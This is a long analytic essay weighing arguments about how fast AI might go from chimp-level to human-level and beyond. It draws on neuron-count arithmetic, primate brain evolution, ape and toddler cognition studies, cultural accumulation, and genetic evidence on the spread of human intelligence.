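Both of Alexander's timelines have AI climb from rat to chimp in fifteen years, so that step can serve as a ruler for the next one. Let *r*, *c* and *h* be the measurements for a rodent, a chimp and a human. If AI gains the same amount every year, the step from chimp to human takes

15 × (*h* − *c*) / (*c* − *r*) years.

If AI instead multiplies by the same factor every year, the step takes

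15 × log(*h* / *c*) / log(*c* / *r*) years.

In Alexander's encephalization quotients, the difference between chimp and human is two and a half times the difference between mouse and chimp. If going from mouse to chimp takes fifteen years and growth is linear, going from chimp to human takes 37.5 years. If growth is exponential, the second step takes only about ten years, because the chimp's quotient is five times the mouse's while the human's is three times the chimp's.

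| Measure | Rodent | Chimp | Human | Chimp to human by subtraction | Chimp to human by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encephalization quotient | 0.5 (mouse) | 2.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 years | 10 years |
| Brain mass | 2 g (rat) | 400 g | 1,500 g | 41 years | 3.7 years |
| All neurons | 0.2 billion (rat) | 28 billion | 86 billion | 31 years | 3.4 years |
| Cortical neurons | 0.03 billion (rat) | 7.4 billion | 16 billion | 17.5 years | 2.1 years |

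The slow timeline allows 35 years for this step, and Alexander's rescaled timeline allows 19. Someone defending the slow timeline could cite the differences in brain mass or total neurons. Alexander could use the ratios of the same figures, which would imply that even his rescaled timeline is too slow. Subtracting cortical neuron counts gives a result close to his 19 years, though nothing suggests that he chose the number that way.

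Better neuron counts wouldn't bring the two estimates close together. If the human average is anywhere from 61 to 99 billion neurons and we keep the chimp count at 28 billion, subtraction gives 18 to 38 years and division gives 2.4 to 3.8 years.

Subtracting neuron counts makes the distances between animals with small brains tiny. An AI that went from 0.2 to 28 billion neurons in fifteen years by equal steps would gain 1.85 billion a year. At that rate, it would go from no neurons to a rat's 0.2 billion in under six weeks. This scale puts a worm and a rat at almost the same level, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary idea of intelligence.

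### Which arithmetic suits a computer?

Subtracting neuron counts makes sense for measuring how much more energy one animal's brain needs than another's. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) estimates that a brain uses about six kilocalories a day per billion neurons, regardless of its size. A chimp's brain therefore needs 170 more kilocalories a day than a rat's, and a human's needs 350 more than a chimp's. An ape has limited time to find food, so the second increase is about twice as hard to meet. Herculano-Houzel suggests that human ancestors met it by cooking, which releases far more energy from the same food.

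AI developers' computing power grows exponentially, and so does their effective compute, which also counts the gains from better algorithms. Alexander notes in the *Superintelligence FAQ* that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 was a hundred times faster than the fastest of 2006. At that pace, the 140-fold increase from a rat's neurons to a chimp's would take just under eleven years, and the threefold increase from a chimp's to a human's would take less than two and a half. If computing power grew by equal yearly steps instead, machines that started at rat size and grew tenfold in the first year would grow by only about two per cent in the year before they reached human size.

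So division suits computers better, at least for their inputs. Whether it also suits intelligence depends on how ability responds to those inputs. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, AI gains a steady two points a year only if every doubling adds the same number of points, which means ability has to rise with the logarithm of computing power. A commenter on *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives the example of early chess programs, which examined every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth. Each extra move of depth multiplied the work, so as computers kept doubling in speed, the number of moves they could look ahead grew steadily. General intelligence may or may not behave like that.

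Herculano-Houzel, however, thinks cognitive ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, perhaps with sudden gains once a brain passes some critical size. Purely for illustration, if ability doubled with every ten billion neurons and a brain with none scored 1, a rat would score 1.01, a chimp 7 and a human 388. The step from chimp to human would be 64 times as large as the step from rat to chimp. If the smaller step took 15 years, the larger one would take 960 years at the same number of points a year.

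The figure of 960 years assumes that ability rises steadily, so it doesn't show that the slow timeline is too fast. Ability wouldn't rise steadily if developers kept multiplying their inputs. If AI needed only what a brain needs, developers would still get from 28 to 86 billion neurons in 3.4 years, and ability would rise sharply over that time. AI could therefore cross the distance from chimp to human quickly even if that distance is enormous. As long as ability depends on inputs in the same way for AI as for brains, the definition of a point doesn't affect the date at which AI matches people.

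AI may need more computing power per neuron than a brain does. Suppose matching a brain with three times the neurons takes nine times the computing power, because developers also train bigger systems on more data. By the same rule, the step from rat to chimp would take about 20,000 times the computing power instead of 140 times. Both steps would take twice as long at a given rate of growth. If the step from rat to chimp takes fifteen years, the step from chimp to human still takes 3.4 years.

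The slow timeline is right only if the exchange rate gets much worse between chimp and human. If input grows by a factor of 140 in fifteen years, it grows by a factor of about 100,000 in 35 years at the same rate. For the step from chimp to human to take 35 years, as in the slow timeline, AI would need about 100,000 times more input to cover the distance that evolution covered with three times as many neurons. This could happen if the human brain contains something important that a chimp's lacks and that more neurons alone wouldn't supply.

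### How minor were the changes in structure?

Alexander says in the *Superintelligence FAQ* that getting from chimps to humans took "very minor changes in brain structure". The best support for this is Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. She calculated from other primates that a 1.5-kilogram primate brain should have 93 billion neurons, and the human brain has 86 billion. Humans, like other primates, have roughly one other brain cell for every neuron. The human cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but has only 19 per cent of its neurons, a typical share for a mammal. According to *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex*, chimps also share a pattern with humans and macaques, in that neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, have more elaborate branches than those elsewhere.

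The match is looser in the cortex, which matters most here. A primate brain of human size should have 25 billion cortical neurons, but humans have 16 billion. That is more than a third below the prediction, though Herculano-Houzel calls it slightly below expectations. The total for the whole brain is close to the prediction partly because the cerebellum has more neurons than expected, 69 billion rather than 61 billion.

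The method also can't show how the cells were arranged, because it turns the brain into a suspension of loose nuclei. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* makes a similar criticism about the loss of the cortex's layers. A chimp's brain and a human's could both have the expected numbers of cells and still be wired differently. The evidence for a scaled-up brain is therefore strong on the number of cells but weak on how they connect.

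Anatomists have long argued about the relative size of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that it makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimps, figures that go back to the early anatomist Korbinian Brodmann. But *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the region contains about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Part of the disagreement arises because anatomists measure different things and draw the region's border in different places. *A Brain for Speech* offers a compromise in which the prefrontal cortex expanded together with other areas that combine information, while areas that handle raw sensation and movement changed less.

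Even if evolution only added neurons, the brain's wiring would change. *In the Light of Evolution* explains that in primates, the share of cortical neurons with long-distance connections falls as the cortex grows, by about a tenth for each doubling. Some changes also seem specific to humans. Rogier Mars and his colleagues compared maps of connections in humans, chimps and macaques, and found patterns in the temporal and parietal cortex, at the side and upper back of the brain, that appeared only in humans (covered in BBC Science Focus' *We’ve finally discovered how your brain differs from a chimp’s*). The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) adds that human brains have more synapses (the junctions between neurons) in a given volume than other primates' do. The older studies that Herculano-Houzel cites suggested that this density is constant across species.

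Genetics supports both sides. Several genes found only in the human line affect how many neurons a brain produces. Adding one of them, ARHGAP11B, to mouse embryos increases the number of cells that give rise to cortical neurons, and sometimes makes the normally smooth cortex fold. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that monkeys, apes and especially humans got their larger brains mainly by accumulating copies of one stretch of DNA. In brain tissue grown in the laboratory, the earliest human brain cells take a few days longer to mature than those of apes, and keep multiplying in the meantime. These are all ways of getting more neurons from much the same brain plan.

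Another human gene, SRGAP2C, slows the maturing of synapses, the connections between neurons, and mice that carry it end up with more of them. Studies since 2022 have compared gene activity in individual cells from human and ape cortex. They found nearly all the same cell types in both, but hundreds of genes, including many that affect synapses, are either more active or less active in human cells.

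"Very minor" is therefore a fair description of the differences in the brain's parts. It is too strong for the wiring and the timing of development, where researchers are still finding differences and nobody knows which ones matter. Even the simplest of these changes might be hard for an engineer to copy, because a gene that keeps brain cells dividing for a few more days works only in an embryo that can already turn those cells into a functioning cortex.

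### Did evolution mainly add computing power?

Alexander goes further in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, suggesting that once evolution had discovered certain key insights, it increased intelligence by adding computing power, through bigger brains and more tightly packed cells. The claim about packing is wrong for neurons. Larger primate brains don't have more neurons per gram than smaller ones, and people have more neurons than chimps because human brains are bigger.

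The claim about size has better support. *In the Light of Evolution* uses the volume of fossil skulls to estimate 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its close relatives, about 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. The number roughly tripled over the few million years in which human ancestors began to make stone tools and use fire. But the estimates assume that extinct species had as many neurons per gram as living primates, so they can't show changes in how brains were built. They also give Neanderthals about as many neurons as modern people, so if Neanderthals were less capable, total neuron count can't explain it. Part of the reason may be in the frontal cortex, where a gene variant that nearly all living people carry, and that Neanderthals lacked, increases neuron production in experiments.

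Alexander imagines moving a human-level AI from the hardware that ran the Go program AlphaGo to TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which was two hundred times more powerful. He guesses that the AI's IQ might go from 100 to 200 or 300. But if he is right, and a threefold increase in computing power separates people from chimps, then a two-hundredfold increase is nearly five such steps. If each step is worth as much as the first, the AI would be much further above people than people are above chimps as soon as it ran on the new hardware. If that is hard to believe, there is reason to doubt that computing power was the main difference between people and chimps.

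Comparing gorillas with baboons suggests that each tripling of neurons doesn't add the same amount of ability. Herculano-Houzel points out that a human has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla, and a gorilla about three times as many as a baboon. If ability rose steadily with the logarithm of neuron number, gorillas would outclass baboons by as much as people outclass gorillas. Gorillas do better than baboons on laboratory tests, but they have no lead comparable to the human lead in technology. Herculano-Houzel's explanation is that extra neurons add more ability in a brain that is already large. Alternatively, much of the human lead may come from what people learn from one another, which a count of neurons in one brain wouldn't include.

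## Is the gap between chimps and humans a gap in individual intelligence?

Alexander's ladder ranks chimps and average humans by individual intelligence. But people rarely rely on their own brains alone to solve a problem. Someone who can count, read a map or purify water learned how from other people, who had learned it from others in turn. If much of the human lead over chimps comes from this shared knowledge, the gap between them isn't purely one of individual intelligence, and it is a poor guide to how long AI would take to cross it.

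### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared two explanations of the human lead over apes. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, bigger brains make people better at everything, so they remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, young children have special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and use them to acquire most other skills. If the general hypothesis is right, small children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, children at some age should handle objects no better than apes do but already learn far more from people.

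The researchers tested 106 chimps aged 3 to 21 at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each attempted 16 tasks, ten about objects and six about other minds, which took three to five hours over several days.

| Scale | Example of a task | Children | Chimps | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
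| Space | Find a reward after the cups change places | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | Choose the larger of two amounts | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | Tell from a rattle which cup holds the reward | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Social learning | Copy a solution that someone demonstrates | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | Find a reward by following someone's pointing | 72% | 57% | 55% |
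| Theory of mind | Work out what someone is trying to do | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |

Herrmann and colleagues took these scores as strong support for the cultural hypothesis and no support for the general one. But the tie on physical tasks depends on one causality task, which gave each subject a single chance to pull in a reward with a stick. In that task, 74 per cent of chimps succeeded, against 23 per cent of children. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimps 63. Without the stick task, the children would lead on the physical tasks as a whole by about 73 per cent to 67. The researchers also mention the possibility that people are unusually good at reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

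The gap on social tasks also depends heavily on one test, social learning, which had only three trials but makes up a third of the social score and about two thirds of the children's lead. Without it, the children would be ahead by 20 points instead of 38. That is still a large gap, and social learning is the skill that matters most to the cultural hypothesis.

Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes *Science* as saying that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimps. So the tie on object tasks can't show that adult humans and adult chimps reason equally well about objects. The more informative result is that children who only match chimps on those tasks are already far better than them at learning from others.

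### Were the tests fair to the apes?

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that studies like this one don't separate the effects of species from those of upbringing. The children had spent their whole lives among people who point at things, while most of the apes had not. The groups also differed in age (every ape was older than every child), in how researchers recruited them, and in where and how they were tested. In an earlier study of pointing, two of the apes had grown up in human surroundings, and when Leavens compared only those two with the children, the apes did about as well. Two apes is a very small sample, but the result suggests that experience matters on this kind of task.

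Herrmann and colleagues anticipated some of this. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers and were bolder than the children around new people and objects. Bolder apes did no better on the social tasks, so shyness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

Captivity could still have affected the results. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, note that many captive apes lost their mothers when young, and that nobody knows how long the effects last. They warn against treating the performance of traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit for the species. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* also reports that researchers rarely check whether animal tests give reliable results. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, tested this by repeating five tasks with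 captive apes of four species. Individual apes differed in stable ways, and the conditions in which they had developed helped predict their performance.

Results from other animals make it hard to use these scores to judge how far apart species are in intelligence. Bonobos score much like chimps, but so do animals much less closely related to humans. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 13 macaques and five baboons, whose ancestors split from those of apes 24 to 29 million years ago. The monkeys' results were broadly similar to the apes'. Chimps beat macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use, and at none of the social tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also scored similarly to apes.

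*Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a study of 37 parrots that often did no better than chance, yet performed about as well as chimps on the social tasks. If parrots can match chimps while mostly guessing, the social tasks may be too hard, or too specific to humans, to reveal differences between animals. Schmitt and colleagues say that the tests were designed around human skills, and so may understate both what other primates can do and how much they differ. The tests suggest that toddlers have something chimps lack, but we can't use them to tell whether a chimp is a tenth or nine tenths of the way from a monkey to a person.

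### What chimps learn from one another

A chimp that ignores a human demonstrator might still learn from another chimp. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 66 chimps in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. The researchers installed a box that released food if a chimp fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. No chimp solved it in three months, even with about 75 balls lying nearby. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 of the other chimps learned to use the box after seeing it done.

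This is evidence that chimps can pick up a skill they don't invent for themselves, which some researchers had doubted. It also suggests that their learning is unreliable. Most of the chimps never solved the box, and one, Renate, was within a metre and a half of 406 successful attempts without ever solving it herself, though she may not have been paying attention every time.

People improve the skills they pass on, so each generation starts from a better version. Biologists call this cumulative culture, and many have considered it uniquely human. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues argue that chimps have a few instances of it. They found genetic markers showing that migrating females once linked sites where chimps use a complex set of tools with sites where chimps use its simpler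 components. Chimps may therefore have built the complex versions by adding to simple ones. One of the researchers, quoted by the University of Zurich, describes chimps' cumulative culture as "at an early stage of development".

Kalan and Tennie write that the existence of ape culture is no longer very controversial, and that researchers now argue about how it works and how it differs from human culture. The difference could be large even if chimps have every ingredient of human culture to a small degree.

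### How a small change could have a large effect

*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, makes the best-known case that culture explains human success. Henrich describes a feedback loop in which, as a group accumulates useful knowledge, good learners gain more from it and leave more children. Selection then favours bigger brains and better social learning, which allow the group to keep still more knowledge. The timing of human progress supports the view that knowledge matters a great deal. Farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000, so most of the power that people now have over chimps arrived long after human brains had reached roughly their present form.

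A simple sum shows why better copying could matter so much. Suppose that a group invents one new skill per generation, and that each existing skill has a probability *p* of surviving into the next. The number of skills settles at

1 / (1 − *p*).

If half of all skills survive, the group ends up with two skills, and raising the survival rate to 55 per cent increases that to only 2.2. But raising the rate from 90 to 95 per cent increases the number of skills from ten to twenty. Richard Ngo makes the same point in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, citing work by the biologists Lewis and Laland. He writes that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the expected length of the chain of people who pass it on.

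A small difference in how well people copy skills has an even larger effect if old skills help people invent new ones. Suppose that every hundred skills lead to seven new ones each generation. A group that keeps 90 per cent of its skills each generation then has 3 per cent fewer after each one, and after a hundred generations it has lost 95 per cent of them. A group that keeps 95 per cent has 2 per cent more after each generation, and after a hundred generations it has seven times as many skills as it started with.

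These numbers are only illustrations. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that some skills are much easier to copy than others (catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house), so better copying might add skills to a culture a few at a time rather than in a sudden jump. Ngo agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive, but thought accurate copying would matter more where some skills depend on others.

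### Individuals differ too

If access to human culture were all that chimps lacked, a chimp raised among people should end up much like a person. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimp called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with people from infancy. Nim learned over a hundred signs, but Terrace concluded that the chimp had not learned to make sentences. Human toddlers learn to make them from ordinary conversation. Ngo adds that no other animal seems to have even a rudimentary language, including parrots, which can pronounce words.

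Herrmann and colleagues also found that the children were better than the apes at restraining an impulse. In all three species, individuals with more restraint did better on the physical tasks, though not on the social ones. Restraint helps with any plan that requires waiting, so the children's advantage looks general as well as social. Captive chimps have planned ahead by hoarding stones to throw later, but people plan over years. It is hard to say how much of that ability comes from the human brain and how much from calendars, writing and other people's advice.

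The ability to learn from others belongs to the individual brain, so the gap between chimps and humans is partly a gap in individual ability, and culture has greatly magnified it. A single intelligence score for humans combines what a person's brain can do with the knowledge their society has built up. Two systems could differ a little in the first and enormously in the second, and a single score for each can't show that.

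### Could chimps easily have had more culture?

Christiano holds that humans jumped ahead because evolution had not been selecting for culture, and that AI developers won't neglect anything so useful. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo asks why chimps have so little culture. He thinks they have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, such as reading emotions, but lack language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

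He puts a 40 per cent probability on culture being of little use to an animal until its other skills are good enough. An animal that copies badly gains little from copying slightly better, as in the calculations above, and culture may also be more valuable in larger groups.

Ngo puts a 45 per cent probability on the idea that culture would have been useful but selection didn't directly favour it. One possible reason is that a speaker needs a listener, and listeners need some protection against lies, so the first animal to talk gains little. Ngo has doubts about this explanation, because other kinds of cooperation face similar problems and have evolved anyway, often starting among relatives. But he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimps useful cultural skills.

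He gives the remaining 15 per cent to the idea that advanced culture is too complex for animals with weaker general and social skills. The ease with which infants learn language may depend on a great deal of earlier evolution.

The 45 per cent explanation is the only one in which the human jump came from a peculiarity in what evolution selected for. If culture becomes useful or possible only once other abilities are in place, AI could improve abruptly at a similar point, even if its developers had been trying to make it useful all along.

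Ngo also doubts that developers would notice every easy improvement. He suspects that nobody who had seen only chimps would have predicted how much they could gain from culture. Christiano could reply that sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology. Ngo thinks AI may be different because its computing power keeps growing. If an idea is worth more when there is more computing power to apply it to, one that developers overlook for ten years will cause a bigger jump when somebody finds it. On the other side, he notes that an AI system, unlike an animal, can rely on people for the skills it lacks, so it can be useful long before it is complete.

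A commenter objected that Ngo's own numbers support a sharp transition more than he admits. On those numbers, Christiano's two claims have a 15 per cent chance of both being true, so his argument has an 85 per cent chance of failing, yet Ngo reported only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that the discussion had become a reply to a reply to a reply, that at each stage he grew less sure it was about the right question, and that it left out most of the other evidence. His answer is reasonable, because the 85 per cent is the chance that one rebuttal of the chimp argument fails, and the chimp argument could be a poor guide to AI for other reasons.

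Another commenter wondered whether Ngo had the logic backwards. If a simple change could have transformed chimps, perhaps one could also transform AI, which would make a sharp transition more likely. Ngo explained that by "simple" he meant a change that about 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could produce. His underlying question was whether monkeys bred for progress towards civilization would get there more smoothly than humans did, and he leaned slightly towards thinking they wouldn't.

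A defender of Christiano disagreed, because a breeder could reward every early sign of culture. The same commenter argued that developers don't need to be cleverer than evolution for AI to improve smoothly, only to keep choosing the more useful system, which evolution never did. That seems to me the better reading of Christiano, but it works only if useful abilities come in small steps, and Ngo's doubts about that still stand.

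### No AI has stood where the chimp stands

Both sides of the debate imagine AI moving from chimp-like abilities to human ones. Language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, took a different route. Developers train them on huge amounts of human writing, so they have access to human culture from the start. A chimp has a good memory, some grasp of causes and very little inherited knowledge. Early language models could repeat facts that took people centuries to discover, yet fail at problems a child could solve.

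One could define chimp-level AI as a system that would do about as well as a chimp if it replaced the brain in a chimp's body. Nobody has built one, and few developers have a reason to try. A chatbot would fail that test immediately, though it can write an essay, which a chimp can't. It therefore makes little sense to rank chatbots above or below chimps on a single scale of intelligence.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope attributes the human jump to people's ability to pass on what they learn, so that knowledge builds up. Chimps also have culture, so the contrast isn't absolute, but the difference in scale is enormous. AI developers already train their systems on what people have learned, so AI can't gain this advantage for the first time when it later reaches some human threshold. It could still gain from new ways of sharing knowledge, especially since software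 can be copied perfectly. Perfect copying makes *p* equal to 1 in the sums above, so the stock of skills never stops growing.

In both of his timelines, Alexander assumes that AI advances from rat-level to chimp-level intelligence. No AI system has done this, so nobody can use the speed of that step to predict the speed of the next. AI trained on human writing could also match ordinary people at many tasks without passing through a chimp-like stage.

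A system that learns from people might progress more slowly once it reaches the edge of human knowledge, because it can copy what people have written but has to discover anything they haven't. This is a weaker reason to expect AI to take fifty years to get from the level of an average human to Einstein's, because Einstein's papers are available to copy too.

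## Does the similarity of human brains make the human range narrow?

Katja Grace's 2015 essay for AI Impacts explained what is wrong with the strongest-sounding argument for a narrow human range in Alexander's FAQ, which came out a year later. The argument is that Einstein needed no new evolution, only an ordinary human brain that happened to turn out very well, so a machine that could match an average person would seem to need only a small change to match Einstein.

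### Better designs and better copies

Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same. Some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Their owner is also building a car from scratch, which is still slower than any of them. Because the rocket cars are so alike, the owner expects the new car to be going very fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

But a slow car in the yard may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done. The home-made car still needs that work, and Grace suggests that making it equally fast might take two centuries. Likewise, the smartest people may have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else, rather than a better design. A developer whose AI performs like a severely impaired person doesn't have that design to repair.

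Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, but that wasn't a sign that it would soon overtake living humans. A commenter objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, but said that clever and less clever brains must also differ in important ways that their structure doesn't reveal.

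Her argument refutes the inference that a developer who has matched one person must be close to matching another because the two people's brains have nearly the same design. It doesn't show that the human range is wide or how long AI will take to cross it.

If people differ mainly because of faults in individual copies of a shared design, we should compare the best chimp with the best human, because they show what evolution's designs can do. The average human is somewhere below that level. Grace accepted that if selection for intelligence was weak, the best chimp and the best human should be fairly close together. AI could still take a while to get from the level of an ordinary chimp to Einstein's if the human range is wide.

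The commenter who objected to the dead-brain comparison also asked whether AI might quickly produce better copies of its own design. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI is by definition the best anyone has managed to build, and it would be strange for developers to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Her answer is weaker than it was in 2015, because developers now train the same basic design at many sizes and often get a better system by using more data and computing power. A developer can therefore have a good design but too little computing power to make full use of it.

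### Why people would differ anyway

Grace also gives a reason to expect large differences between people, however hard it is to improve a brain. Every child carries some new mutations, and some of them make the brain work less well. If intelligence helps people survive and have children, selection removes these harmful mutations. The number of them in the population, called the mutational load, stops growing once selection removes them as fast as they arise.

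A simplified version of the mathematics shows what determines the spread. Suppose each child has *U* new mutations that lower intelligence, that each mutation reduces its carriers' expected number of children by a fraction *s*, and that each lowers their score by *d* points. The average person then carries *U* / *s* of these mutations. If people inherit them independently, the standard deviation of scores, which measures how widely people are spread around the average, is

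*d* × √(*U* / *s*).

If there is one new mutation per child, and each mutation reduces a person's number of offspring by 1 per cent and lowers their score by 1.5 points, the average person carries 100 of these mutations and the standard deviation is 15 points. Stronger selection would narrow the spread and a higher mutation rate would widen it. The formula doesn't include the difficulty of designing a better brain, so people would differ by the same amount whether engineers needed a year or a thousand years to improve on the human brain.

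Grace argues that we can infer little about brain design from the spread in human ability, because we would have expected people to vary anyway. The exception is if the harm done by a typical mutation is closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly better brain.

### What the genes show

All this assumes that harmful mutations cause much of the variation, which geneticists can now test. If they do, rare variants should account for much of the difference between people, because selection keeps harmful variants rare. An early test, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no link between the number of such variants and cognitive ability in 1,596 Scots.

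Much larger samples do show a link between rare, damaging genetic variants and cognition. Many come from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers. Its reasoning test gives people two minutes to answer 13 questions (*Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*). *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that participants with more of these variants had less education, slower reactions and lower reasoning scores. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link in 76,783 participants, using a broader measure of cognition.

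van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, identified 26 genes in which rare damaging variants affect reasoning scores. In all 26 the variants lower them, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one. These are good candidates for broken fuel tanks, but very few people have them. Only 154 of 438,285 participants carried the relevant variants in the gene ANKRD12, for example. Carriers scored half a standard deviation lower on average, which accounts for less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the variation in scores.

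Researchers have also estimated how much of the variation different kinds of genetic variants explain together. Here, a variant is common if it makes up at least 1 per cent of the copies of that stretch of DNA in the population.

| What the estimate includes | Share of variation in cognitive scores | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Common variants | 16–23% | van den Berg and colleagues |
| Rare variants in the DNA that codes for proteins | about 1% | Malawsky and colleagues |
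| Common and rare variants across the whole genome | 33% | Wainschtein and colleagues |
| Genetic effects inferred from how alike relatives are | 41% | Wainschtein and colleagues |
| Genetic effects inferred from twins and siblings | 60–80% | van den Berg and colleagues |

The 1 per cent estimate comes from earlier work cited in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026), and it may be too low. According to *A method to estimate the contribution of rare coding variants*, methods that pool all the rare variants in a gene miss about 79 per cent of those variants' contribution, on average across 31 traits. If the estimate has that weakness, the true figure is nearer 5 per cent. The 1 per cent estimate also leaves out rare variants in the rest of the genome.

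Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, included rare variants by using the whole genomes of 347,630 people. Rare variants made up 22 per cent of the genetic contribution they found for the average trait, and 43 per cent for education. If the share for reasoning scores is between those two figures, rare variants account for 7 to 14 per cent of the total variation in the scores.

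An older study allows a larger role for harmful mutations. Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*, studied about 20,000 Scots, many of them related. Common variants explained 23 per cent of the variation in intelligence, and other genetic effects that run in families explained a further 31 per cent. They considered these results consistent with a balance between mutation and selection. But relatives also share surroundings, whose effects are hard to separate completely from those of genes, so the later count from whole genomes is probably a better guide to rare variants.

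That count leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained, but much of that is probably noise. Alexander's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* (Astral Codex Ten) gives the reliability of the UK Biobank test as 0.61, so about 39 per cent of the variation in scores comes from chance and other temporary influences. Correcting for this would raise the genetic share from 33 per cent to about 55 per cent.

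An error in the other direction is also possible. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* reports that the estimates for education and reasoning fell from 48 to 61 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent as the researchers corrected for ancestry and birthplace. Nobody knows whether they corrected too little or too much.

Harmful mutations lower intelligence, but there is little evidence that rare ones cause most of the differences between people. Grace's broader point still holds, because it doesn't require the faults to be rare. Common variants have tiny effects, and everyone inherits a different mix of thousands of them. A person with a lucky mix, better childhood nutrition or fewer childhood illnesses has a better copy of the human design, but this is little help to a developer who doesn't have the design.

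### Why IQ can't settle the width

Even a complete list of the genes involved wouldn't show how wide the human range is, because explaining a third of the variation doesn't show how large the variation is. IQ scores don't show it either, because they are based on rank. Test makers rank a large sample of people by how many questions they got right, then assign scores that form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who beats 84 per cent of the sample gets 115, and someone who beats 98 per cent gets about 130, however much they differ in ability.

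If everyone's difference from the average shrank to a tenth of its size, the ranking would stay the same, and a newly calibrated test would give everyone the same IQ as before. Genetic studies often use ranks too. Chen and colleagues converted their measurements into positions on a bell curve before estimating the effects of genes. A variant that lowers an average person's score by half a standard deviation moves that person from the 50th percentile to the 31st, but we can't tell from this how much worse the person has become at solving problems.

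Raw scores don't solve the problem. Someone who answers 12 of 13 questions correctly isn't necessarily twice as able as someone who answers 6, because their scores depend on which questions the test's author chose.

Very high IQs have no clear meaning. The IQ of 200 that Alexander gives Einstein is 6.7 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that high, but there are only about eight billion people to rank. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander mentions a calculation by Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average, and translates this as an IQ of about 1,000. At 15 points per standard deviation it would be 1,600, but we couldn't tell from either number what such a person could do.

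### Differences in what people can do

Some tasks have natural units, such as papers published or seconds per lap. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives examples where the best people are many times better than mediocre ones. In a 1957 study of scientific laboratories, the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the largest group. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Programmers supposedly differ in productivity by a factor of ten, though people dispute this.

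AI Impacts suggests that the range from mediocre ability to genius could be many times larger than the entire range below it. It adds that such large differences may be uncommon and may come from training, from skills that have little to do with intelligence, or from a mixture of separate abilities.

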